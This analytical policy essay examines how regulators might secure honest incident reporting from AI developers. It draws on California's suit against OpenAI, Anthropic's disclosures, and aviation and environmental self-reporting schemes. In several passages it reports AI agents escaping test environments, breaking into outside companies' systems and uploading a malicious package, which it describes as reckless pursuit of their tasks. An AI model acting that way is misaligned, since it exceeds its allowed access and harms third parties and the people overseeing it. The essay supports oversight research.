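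California's remaining allegation is that OpenAI refused to give the state details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described some of the incidents only in general terms. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of obstructing the investigation.

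OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had "undertaken an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity". According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), he added that the suit seemed to single OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. He has a point about the other laboratories, but they are not accused of answering a subpoena with blog posts, and his statement does not address that charge. OpenAI does not appear to have responded in court by early December. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive the papers, so the lack of a response is not yet meaningful.

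### What a company under investigation may refuse

An investigative subpoena in California is not a court order, and a company that thinks it is too broad can object. The Attorney General can then ask a judge to enforce it. The judge considers whether the state has authority to investigate the subject, whether the demand is specific enough, and whether the information is reasonably relevant. In the introduction to its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling but does not say that the company disobeyed a judge. The state sued less than seven weeks after announcing the September subpoena, and large companies often take months to hand over documents.

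A company may also withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, but this privilege does not cover the underlying facts. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a drug company's lawyers had sent its managers a questionnaire about suspected bribes, and the tax authority wanted the answers. The United States Supreme Court protected the answers but noted that the government could put the same questions to the managers directly.

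This distinction matters for OpenAI because lawyers had a central role in its response. OpenAI writes that outside lawyers took part, along with experts hired to assist them, including the security firm CrowdStrike. The experts' analysis may therefore be privileged, but the agents' logs are not, because OpenAI would have had them without hiring a lawyer. Even the experts' work may lose its protection if the company needed it for ordinary business. For roughly that reason, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One in 2020 to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, although the bank had arranged for the report through its lawyers.

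A judge will usually order a company to hand over trade secrets and security details, but require the recipients to keep them confidential. A company cannot rely on the constitutional right against self-incrimination, although its employees can do so for themselves.

EU law differs slightly. In competition cases, companies can withhold their correspondence with independent lawyers but not with in-house lawyers. They can refuse to give answers that would amount to admitting an infringement, but they must provide facts and existing documents. The same principles would probably apply when the AI Office asks for information, though no court has yet had to decide this.

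Refusing to hand over something is poor evidence of bad faith. California law forbids courts to draw any inference from a valid claim of privilege, because people would otherwise be afraid to consult lawyers. A careful lawyer would also volunteer little because the penalties could be large. California is seeking $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be only $400,000, but California courts have sometimes counted one for each person misled, and OpenAI has very many users.

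How a company refuses is more revealing. A company acting in good faith would say what it was withholding and why, offer sensitive files for inspection under confidentiality, and answer plain questions of fact. A list of incidents, with the date of each, who was affected and how badly, is mostly factual. OpenAI's conduct would fail an objective test if a court found that it had withheld such a list without a proper objection, but might well pass if it was still negotiating over a very broad demand when the state sued. The letters between the two sides would settle this, but they are not public.

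### The dismissed researchers

In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Duball reports that one of them had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It calls this a breach of trust and denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disagree. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, and that he was given no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored. In their letter to OpenAI's safety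 oversight groups, the researchers say Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality policy for the sake of safety. OpenAI is entitled to keep some secrets from its own investigators, especially those that have nothing to do with the incident. But if Korbak told METR things it needed to know, and OpenAI dismissed him for it, the company punished the candour it had publicly promised. Nobody has said what information was involved, so outsiders cannot tell which of these happened.

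The dismissals may do harm even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Whoever answers METR's questions next time will remember the dismissals, and the researchers say they fear that OpenAI's statements about the affair have already discouraged open disagreement. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those who report them to a private evaluator such as METR.

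### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. By 9 September it had described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

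Anthropic could have blamed only human error and a misinformed model, but it also said that the models had behaved badly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It reported finding no attempt at concealment in the four cases. A company that volunteers an unfavourable judgment about its own product does much of what objective good faith requires. The record is less clear on whether Anthropic told the affected organisations as soon as it could. Testers working for the British government also reported a separate incident that was not on Anthropic's list.

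Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says that the AI Office judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed to be insufficient. The office then sent both companies requests for information on security, outside evaluation and model monitoring. The requests to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained access to three outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

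A voluntary document can be honest and still fall short of what a regulator needs, so the AI Office's verdict does not show that either company acted in bad faith. The companies' answers to the follow-up questions would be better evidence, particularly if they included facts the AI Office had not known to ask about.

Much less is known about Meta and Google. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed that one of its models hacked another company during testing. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google had similarly confirmed that Gemini had got into three companies' systems. Confirming an incident is honest but falls short of volunteering the information. It is unclear whether either company had already told the victims or any regulator, so we can't fairly say whether either met the standard.

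American authorities have begun their own investigations. The OECD incident monitor's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) reports that Alabama opened one over the summer. In October, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission had confirmed sending subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer-protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives and had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies. The companies' responses are not public.

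In a consumer-protection inquiry, the agency will look closely at what companies have told the public. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published long accounts of their own incidents, which investigators can now search for mistakes. Both companies had serious incidents to explain, so the subpoenas do not show that the agency was punishing openness. A lawyer at a company that had published nothing could still conclude that keeping quiet had been wise.

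## Do cooperative or adversarial regimes produce more honest reporting?

A company deciding whether to report a problem will look at how the regulator has treated others that did. Cooperative regulation relies first on information-sharing and persuasion, and keeps penalties for companies that abuse it. About forty years of research in factories, airports and tax offices favours this approach, but mainly where the regulator can check what companies tell it. The American aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing for information about the 737 MAX, but Boeing misled it, and two crashes killed 346 people.

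### Rule books, lawsuits and pyramids

In *Going by the Book* (1982), the political scientists Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan criticised inspectors who enforce every rule to the letter. Such an inspector might cite a factory for a guard rail that is slightly too low in a corner nobody uses. He may also miss a serious danger that no rule covers, and the managers he has annoyed have little reason to point it out. Bardach and Kagan preferred inspectors who overlook trivial breaches and in return get managers' help with the important problems.

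Kagan argued in *Adversarial Legalism* (2001) that American government makes and enforces policy largely through litigation, with detailed rules, heavy penalties and lawyers contesting each step. He saw benefits in this, because lawsuits let outsiders challenge powerful companies and can bring out documents that no company would volunteer. But litigation is slow and expensive, and it encourages companies to give regulators only what the law compels.

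Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite tried to combine the two styles in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured enforcement as a pyramid with persuasion at the base. If a company doesn't respond, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then to civil penalties, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally revocation. When the company improves, the regulator moves back down. Ayres and Braithwaite expected a regulator with severe powers to use them rarely, because most companies would settle matters near the base.

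### Why both sides choose suspicion

Ayres and Braithwaite built on a model of mutual distrust. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, imagined a company and a pollution agency that each have two options. The company can comply in earnest or evade. The agency can be flexible and accept any method that works, or be strict and insist on the letter of the rules. His illustrative figures show the pollution avoided each year and the company's total annual cost, including any sanctions:

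| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Company complies** | 100 tons avoided; company pays $2 million | 125 tons avoided; company pays $4 million |
| **Company evades** | 50 tons avoided; company pays $1 million | 75 tons avoided; company pays $3 million |

Two of these outcomes are loosely based on real cases in California. One manufacturer persuaded its local agency that a thicker oil would cut emissions more than the scrubber the law required, and saved millions of dollars. In another district, a company fought a similar rule for years, then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it at minimal efficiency.

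Suppose the two sides meet only once. The company saves $1 million by evading, whether the agency is flexible or strict, and the agency gains 25 tons by being strict, whatever the company does. So the company evades, the agency is strict, and the agency gets 75 tons while the company pays $3 million. Both would have preferred 100 tons and $2 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen without malice on either side.

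In the successful California case, the company and the agency both knew the risk. The company had to develop its alternative without formal approval, and the agency had to accept it without knowing how accurate the company's estimates were. The company sent formal letters about its progress, but officials would discuss them only by phone.

An AI developer that reports a near miss takes a similar risk, because the regulator may use the report as evidence against it instead of helping it fix the fault.

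### How a shared future helps

Companies and regulators usually deal with each other repeatedly, and Scholz showed that this can change the outcome. The agency can follow a tit-for-tat rule, in which it starts out flexible, is strict in the round after any evasion, and becomes flexible again once the company complies.

The company's best response depends on how much it cares about later years. Suppose it counts a cost due next year at 80 per cent of its face value, a cost due the year after at 64 per cent, and so on. Scholz thought this was roughly right for an average industrial company. Complying every year then costs $10 million in today's money. Evading every year costs $1 million in the first year and $3 million in each later year, which comes to $13 million in today's money. Alternating between the two costs about $11.7 million.

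More generally, if the company counts a dollar of next year's costs as a fraction *w* of a dollar today, complying every year costs 2/(1 − *w*) million dollars and evading every year costs 1 + 3*w*/(1 − *w*) million. Complying is cheaper whenever *w* is above 0.5.

Sanctions can make cooperation easier to sustain. In another of Scholz's examples, the fraction needed to sustain it fell from 0.67 to 0.24 when compliant companies received lower sanctions and flexible enforcement led to fewer sanctions. Raising every company's sanction by the same amount would not have changed the fraction. The difference between how a regulator treats companies that report problems and companies that hide them may therefore matter more for candour than the maximum fine.

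Tit for tat works only if the agency finds out what the company did. The longer that takes, the less the company fears the response, and if the agency never finds out, the company has a strong incentive to cheat. Scholz expected new agencies to struggle, because it takes time for them to learn what level of enforcement works and for companies to learn that cooperation benefits them. A public catastrophe can also damage an established relationship, since an agency under pressure may crack down on cooperative companies along with the rest.

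### American factories that reported themselves

Some of the best evidence on how companies behave comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s Audit Policy, which dates from the mid-1990s. A company that finds its own violation, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid the part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness. The EPA can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm do not qualify.

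*Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, found that facilities were more likely to disclose a violation under the policy if the authorities had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or if the EPA had singled them out for extra scrutiny. Large facilities also disclosed more often.

Companies that disclose violations also promise to police themselves, which Short, in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, calls going "above and beyond what's required by law". In 2010 she and Toffel published a study of whether companies kept such promises, using data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to when they had a poor record or had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions,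 which suggests that explicit threats can lead companies to disclose violations without changing their conduct much.

The most encouraging result comes from *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), which found that companies improved both their compliance and their environmental performance after disclosing. It also found that regulators had meanwhile moved enforcement resources away from these companies, and the improvement suggests that the companies deserved this. But an earlier version of the study, a 2008 working paper, found these effects only among facilities with clean records.

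Pfaff and Sanchirico, in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), found that the violations companies reported themselves were typically minor compared with those the EPA discovered. Looking for serious violations can be expensive. Occidental Petroleum, for example, had to monitor 140,000 points in Texas for possible leaks, which produced at least 4 million measurements. Looking can also be risky, because finding a problem may make it easier for the regulator to find it too.

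Stretesky's *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* (2006) compared 551 companies that used the Audit Policy with 551 that did not but whose violations were discovered anyway. The companies that used the policy mostly reported paperwork failures rather than illegal emissions. Stretesky also found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased disclosure, which contradicts Short and Toffel.

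The choice of comparison group may explain the conflict. Regulators discover many violations through inspections, so Stretesky's second group probably contained unusually many inspected companies, which would tend to hide any effect of inspections on disclosure. Short and Toffel's result on inspections is more convincing, but Stretesky's finding about paperwork agrees with Pfaff and Sanchirico's.

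Together, these studies suggest that a company could abuse the policy by confessing to a few late forms, so that inspectors go elsewhere, while not reporting a serious leak. Toffel and Short's averages show that most companies that disclosed violations probably did not do this. That is reassuring for a regulator of thousands of factories, but less so for a regulator of half a dozen AI developers, any one of which could cause a disaster.

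### What pilots and controllers will admit

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into high ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks earlier, but their warning had not reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting programme the following April. Pilots had reason to distrust it because the FAA could also suspend their licences, so the FAA arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead.

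NASA removes anything that could identify the people involved before it passes on what it has learned. It returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as a receipt and normally keeps no copy. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement, but it can still act if it hears about a violation from another source. Even then, under the conditions in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not fine the person or suspend their certificate if:

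- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA can still record the violation, but it waives the penalty because it regards filing a report as a sign of "a constructive attitude". This comes close to rewarding good faith. The words "should have known" make the deadline partly objective. The protection does not cover everything a pilot might confess. NASA forwards reports that fall outside its promise of confidentiality to the authorities with names attached, so it tells people not to send them.

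Incident reporting in Danish aviation fell when reports stopped being confidential. In 1997 the aviation authority had to release the contents of reports under freedom-of-information law, and the following year it received half as many as in 1996 (Christensen, *Learning from Incidents*, 2007). Fear of punishment also discouraged reporting. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that controllers were failing to report cases in which aircraft had come too close together, especially when the controllers were partly to blame.

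Parliament changed the law in 2001 to require pilots, controllers and others to report incidents or face a fine. In return, anyone who reported within 72 hours gained immunity from prosecution and employer discipline, except in cases such as accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The law also made it an offence to breach a reporter's confidentiality.

Air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the first year after it, according to GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) records an increase of more than 75 per cent among pilots. The effect lasted, with the authority receiving 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and, according to Christensen, an average of about 3,700 a year up to early 2007.

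The jump from 15 to 980 exaggerates the gain in candour, because many of the new reports concerned minor events. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, which is a better measure of whether controllers would admit to something serious. The law introduced the duty, the confidentiality and the immunity together, so we cannot tell from these figures how much each contributed. The fall after 1997 is better evidence that confidentiality matters by itself.

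Reports of minor incidents can still be useful. Danish officials noticed many cases of aircraft almost straying onto a runway and ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Reported runway incursions by private aircraft rose to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. The total number of reports remained steady, so pilots had probably not just stopped reporting incursions. In Belgium, the air traffic service skeyes received 2,029 safety reports in 2025, about 20 times as many as 15 years earlier, and treats the growth as a sign of a healthy safety culture (skeyes' *More reporting, reflecting a safety culture well anchored*).

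These programmes mainly protect individuals, who fear for their jobs and licences. A company may also fear lost sales, lawsuits and a falling share price, which immunity from a fine does not prevent.

### Dutch companies and the tax inspector

Cooperative tax programmes test whether companies will volunteer awkward facts. In 2005 the Netherlands began one such programme, horizontal monitoring, with a trial of 20 very large businesses. Participating companies agree to maintain good internal tax controls and to disclose any arrangement the tax authority might dispute. The authority gives its opinion quickly and carries out fewer audits afterwards. If the company and the authority still disagree, they can go to court.

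A company has a commercial reason to be candid with a tax authority that offers early answers, because an early answer is worth more to it than years of uncertainty over a large tax bill. Similarly, an AI developer might disclose a worrying test result sooner if the regulator promised to say promptly whether the planned safeguards were adequate.

A committee led by the tax professor Leo Stevens evaluated the Dutch programme in 2012. The committee supported the approach, and participants generally reported better working relationships. But it could not show that companies complied more fully or that the tax authority saved money, because the authority had not collected suitable data. Good relationships are weak evidence of honest reporting, since a company that had hidden something would also describe the relationship as good. Anyone starting a similar programme for AI should decide at the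 outset how to measure what companies fail to report.

### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

The FAA has long let selected employees of aircraft manufacturers do certification work on its behalf. Boeing gave the 737 MAX new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. Boeing also wanted the FAA to agree that pilots of older 737s could fly the new model without expensive simulator training.

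In a settlement with prosecutors in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on training. They had learned in November 2016 that the MCAS software could operate at much lower speeds than the group believed, but did not correct the group. The group's final report and the pilot manuals both left out MCAS. Faulty sensor readings later triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Prosecutors charged one of the technical pilots, but a jury acquitted him in 2022 after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him.

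In 2020, a US House committee found other omissions. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the agency. In a 2016 survey of employees in that role, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

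The FAA is responsible for one of the most successful cooperative schemes in any industry and for one of the worst failures. A pilot who reports a wrong turn to NASA loses very little, but Boeing would have had to give up a major selling point if it had reported honestly, and its own employees were doing much of the checking. The FAA also had no incident to investigate until the first crash.

Congress responded in December 2020 by specifying safety-critical information that aircraft manufacturers must disclose to the FAA, rather than relying on a general expectation of honesty. The required disclosures include information about systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot. Congress still let the FAA delegate work to company employees but gave the agency more control over it.

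### Capture and the problem of volunteers

Critics called the FAA's relationship with Boeing a case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Capture can happen without bribery when officials depend on a company's engineers to explain its products, come to share the engineers' outlook after years of working together, or hope for a better-paid job at the company.

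The repeated contact and discretion that make cooperative regulation possible also make regulatory capture easier. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving a public-interest group access to everything the regulator sees and the power to act if the regulator fails to. In AI, an independent evaluator such as METR could fill part of this role, but not while developers can edit or redact what it publishes.

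Honest companies may be the ones that join cooperative schemes, so researchers and regulators cannot conclude from their good results that the schemes made them honest. Researchers can adjust for differences in size, industry and past record. They find it much harder to adjust for a new chief executive who decides to clean up a factory and reports its old violations in the same month, when the factory would have improved even without the Audit Policy.

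Scholz quotes a rough estimate by Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles thought that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would always try to break it, and the other 75 per cent would obey if they believed the government would punish the 5 per cent. If he was roughly right, a voluntary scheme would attract the first group, and the honesty of most other companies would depend on how the regulator dealt with those that stayed out.

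### Few developers and short horizons

The small number of frontier developers should make them easier to supervise. In the early 1980s, the American workplace-safety agency had one inspector for every 1,515 sites, whereas California's dairy inspection service had one for every 63 and was known for being more cooperative. An AI regulator could assign several inspectors to each developer. They could also check reports against computer logs, which record an AI agent's actions much more fully than an air traffic controller can remember events. However, it would be hard to keep reports anonymous. NASA can conceal which of thousands of pilots filed a report, but if only five companies could have trained the model in a report, competitors would soon guess which one did.

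Competition weakens tit for tat. In Scholz's model, *w* includes the chance that the company and the agency will meet again. Suppose a developer faces the same costs as his industrial company and values future money the same way, but sees only an even chance that it will still be dealing with the regulator on the same terms next year, perhaps because it expects the race to build better models to be over. Its *w* falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Permanent compliance then costs $3.3 million in today's money and permanent evasion $3 million, so the threat of future strictness no longer makes honesty the cheaper choice. The dollar figures come from a pollution example and don't measure AI companies' real costs, but the logic applies to any developer that thinks the next year or two will decide the race.

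Tit for tat also lets a company deceive the regulator once before the regulator responds. In the pollution example, the agency loses 50 tons of reductions for a year and then becomes strict. If a developer hid a model's ability to attack power grids, the first deception could lead to a disaster that later strictness couldn't undo. An AI regulator therefore needs to carry out some inspections before it has evidence of dishonesty, even at the base of the pyramid, where Ayres and Braithwaite would have it rely mainly on persuasion. Short and Toffel's results suggest that these inspections need not spoil the relationship, since companies kept their promises better when regulators watched them closely.

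The AI Office has been able to fine developers for only a few months, so companies cannot yet tell how it will treat a candid report. It also has little research to guide it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no earlier comprehensive analysis of which institutional designs suit which circumstances. The incidents of 2026 have put regulators under public pressure, and California sued OpenAI within four months of the company's announcement about Hugging Face. Companies may reasonably wonder whether any regulator could keep a promise of leniency after a serious accident.

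### Should reporting every incident count as good faith?

The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* proposes that the AI Office announce that it will treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and will focus on monitoring rather than penalising them. The institute presents this as a softer version of aviation's safe harbour for people who report.

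The proposal improves on the existing leniency for companies that sign the Code of Practice, because a developer would earn the presumption through its conduct and not just its signature. It would also give developers a positive reason to report, beyond the current assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. By Scholz's reasoning, companies should be more likely to be candid if the AI Office visibly treats candid companies differently from secretive ones.

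It is hard to verify that a developer has reported all its incidents, because one that reports nine and hides a tenth looks exactly like one that had only nine. The AI Office would have to look for the tenth itself, for instance by comparing a random sample of logs with the reports. Outsiders could also help, as they did when outside researchers linked OpenAI's agents to the attack on RubyGems. Companies that follow the Code of Practice must already monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases, and must give users and other third parties a way to report incidents, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

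The AI Office would also have to define what counts as an incident. Otherwise a company could read the term narrowly, report everything that fitted its reading, and claim the presumption. The Institute for Law & AI has suggested an approach for California that would also suit Europe. The law would list observable events, such as a model evading its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, or the theft of an unreleased model's weights. Developers would report these events whether or not anybody came to harm, along with near misses and other events they considered important for public safety. The law would also require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, to discourage developers from avoiding bad news.

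A developer that reports its incidents completely is honest about them, but it may still have been reckless in causing them. If it reported ten break-ins in full detail and did nothing to prevent an eleventh, it would be strange to say it had acted entirely in good faith. The FAA's conditions offer a better model. Under similar conditions, the AI Office could waive penalties for inadvertent breaches that a developer reported promptly, but not for deliberate or reckless ones, or for a fault that the developer had already reported and failed to fix.

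A developer that hid an incident should lose the presumption of good faith but have a way to regain it. Scholz points out that a permanent blacklist deters minor cheating but gives the companies on it no reason to improve. A year or two of full inspections with no further concealment might be enough, though nobody has tested such a period for AI.

The AI Office also couldn't make promises on behalf of other authorities. The AI Act allows it to share some information with American regulators, which the institute considers an advantage, but a company's lawyer would see as a reason to write less. Under a compromise suggested by the FAA's approach, authorities would agree not to use the report itself as evidence but could still investigate the incident by other means. Private claimants would also keep their rights, since the AI Office has no power to waive them.

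GAIN Working Group E recommends separating the people who collect and analyse reports from those who can punish, but the AI Office does both. Near misses that fall outside the AI Act could instead go to an independent body, much as pilots' reports go to NASA. That body could accept reports directly from a developer's staff, so an engineer who saw an agent bypass its controls would not have to wait for her employer to decide whether it mattered. She would need protection from dismissal, which the Danish law gave air traffic controllers from the start.

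## Could a duty of good faith be enforced against an AI developer?

If the AI Office fined a developer for bad faith, the company's lawyers would probably first argue that the duty was too vague to punish anyone for breaching it. They might add that no single employee had known all the facts, and object to some of the Office's questions as attempts to extract a confession. In the United States, they would also argue that the government cannot force a company to speak. All of these arguments have some merit, but a legislature can weaken most of them by wording the duty carefully.

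### Fines under a vague rule

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishment without law. The European Court of Human Rights reads this as requiring offences to be defined clearly enough for people to foresee, with legal advice if necessary, what will make them liable. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains the same guarantee and binds the Commission. Calling a penalty "administrative" doesn't avoid the requirement, because the human rights court looks at the penalty's purpose and severity. In 2011 it treated a large Italian competition fine as criminal under the Convention, and a fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would probably be treated the same way.

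The law does not have to be very clear, at least when it applies to professionals. A French supermarket manager named Cantoni was prosecuted for selling products, such as vitamin C, that only pharmacists could sell. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint that the legal definition of a medicine was too vague, partly because someone who runs a business can be expected to take legal advice about its risks. Frontier developers can easily get legal advice too. But Cantoni's lawyers could have read decades of French decisions about what counts as a medicine, while the first developer to face a fine for breaching a duty of good faith would have no similar decisions to consult.

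Article 103(2) of Germany's Basic Law contains a comparable rule, which also covers administrative fines. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court applied it to breach of trust, the crime of betraying a duty to look after someone else's assets. The wording of that offence is almost as open as that of good faith. The court upheld the offence but told the criminal courts to make it more precise through their decisions, and it overturned some bank executives' convictions because the lower courts had not properly established a financial loss. An open-ended offence can therefore be valid in German law if judges narrow it, but that again depends on having enough cases.

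An American case comes closer to the developer's situation. David Safavian, a senior official at the agency that manages federal property, asked its ethics lawyers whether he could join the lobbyist Jack Abramoff on a golf trip to Scotland. He did not mention that Abramoff was interested in property the agency controlled. A jury convicted him of concealing facts, among other offenses. In 2008 a federal appeals court overturned the concealment convictions because general ethical standards had not given him fair notice that he had to volunteer this information. The court also rejected the government's argument that once he began to explain the trip, he had to tell the whole story.

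A developer prosecuted for concealment under a bare duty of good faith would cite Safavian's case. The argument would be less successful against a purely civil penalty, since American courts tolerate more vagueness in civil and economic regulation than in criminal law.

### A principle, a list and a warning

A legislature can best answer the vagueness objection by stating a general principle, listing examples of what it requires, and having the regulator publish guidance. In March 2026, a federal judge in California considered a similar design in a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI to AB 2013, a state law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. The law lists twelve topics that a summary must cover but says the list is not complete, and xAI complained that it could not tell what else to include. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California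 AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Judge Jesus Bernal thought the list was probably clear enough, because even a law with no list can be clear enough. He was deciding only whether to block the law while the case continued, so his final ruling may differ.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with high-level principles for frontier AI and adding specific rules over time. Rules give companies more certainty and are cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that does not yet know exactly which behaviour it wants. The recommendation depends on several assumptions, including that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty. Schuett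 and colleagues accept that anyone who disputes these assumptions might prefer more rules.

Their assumption about uncertainty is easier to accept for safety practices than for fines. A company can cope with not knowing exactly how to secure its computers, but it can fairly complain if a regulator fines it under a standard that nobody had explained. The incidents of 2026 have also made some rules easier to write. A regulator can now list an agent breaking into another company during a test, an event it would have had to imagine in 2024.

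For conduct that is not on the list, a warning could come before any fine. The Federal Trade Commission already works roughly this way when it enforces the very broad ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It generally cannot fine a company for a first breach. Instead, it issues an order, and a company that violates the order can face a penalty. The order has to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order that required LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, to make its data security reasonable, because the order did not say what LabMD had to do.

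Under such a system, an AI regulator that discovered an unlisted omission could order the developer to report, within five days, every test in which a model took control of a network without help. The developer would then know what it had to do, but it would go unpunished the first time it used each new kind of concealment. Lawmakers can limit the damage by listing the most dangerous omissions from the start, with fines for a first breach.

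### What does a company know?

Suppose a tester sees a model break out of its test environment. An engineer on another team knows that the company runs the model for customers in the same kind of environment. A third employee, who knows neither fact, writes in the company's safety report that customers' systems are well isolated. The report is misleading, but none of the three has lied.

American courts disagree about whether to combine what different employees knew when judging a company. In the 1980s, a customer of the Bank of New England repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The law required the bank to report such withdrawals to the government, but the bank argued that no single employee had both known about them and understood the law. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the bank's conviction and ruled that a jury could combine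 its employees' knowledge. In 2010 another appeals court refused to do this in a case about a contractor that had not told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about its conflicts of interest. The court feared that combining several innocent people's knowledge would make a company guilty of a fraud that nobody had committed.

German law makes a similar distinction. Courts can treat a company as knowing whatever a well-run organisation would have recorded and passed on. But in 2016 the Bundesgerichtshof refused to combine the knowledge of several employees into the immoral intention that section 826 requires.

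The problem largely disappears if carelessness is enough for a fine. Berlin's data-protection authority fined Deutsche Wohnen, a large landlord, for keeping tenants' personal data too long. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a fine requires an intentional or negligent breach, but that the company's management need not have acted or even known about it. The AI Act also lets the Commission fine developers for negligence, so the same reasoning would probably apply. The Office could then ask why the tester's discovery never reached the person writing the report, without having to find one person who knew everything.

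### Records and auditors

A legislature can also make it much harder for executives to claim that they were never told about a problem, by requiring them to certify their company's reports. After the fraud at the energy company Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required chief executives and finance chiefs of listed American companies to certify their financial reports and to confirm that they had set up controls to bring important information to their attention. An equivalent rule for AI could require a named executive to certify each safety report and to keep a file of every serious test result, showing who received it, when, and why the company did or did not report it.

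The Institute for Law & AI wants California to make developers preserve evidence of an incident for five years. It also wants the state's emergency office to be able to compel records and testimony, and to examine the systems involved with help from outside experts. The Institute points out that the confidential summaries large developers send the state about their internal models need to contain only the assessments the developers chose to carry out, so a developer can limit what the state learns by doing fewer assessments.

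Auditors could check such files against other evidence. Brundage and colleagues want them to see records of governance decisions and of how a company allocates its computing power, and to interview staff. The computing records would be especially useful because they are much harder to alter afterwards than the minutes of a meeting. A company whose records show that it used a week of computing time on a hacking test cannot easily claim that it never ran one.

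### People on the inside

Employees may be the only witnesses to a decision to leave something out. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that when California prohibited misleading statements about catastrophic risk, it also gave employees a protected way to report them. State law already protected employees who, with reasonable cause, report violations of the law to the government, so that protection extended to reports of anything SB 53 made illegal.

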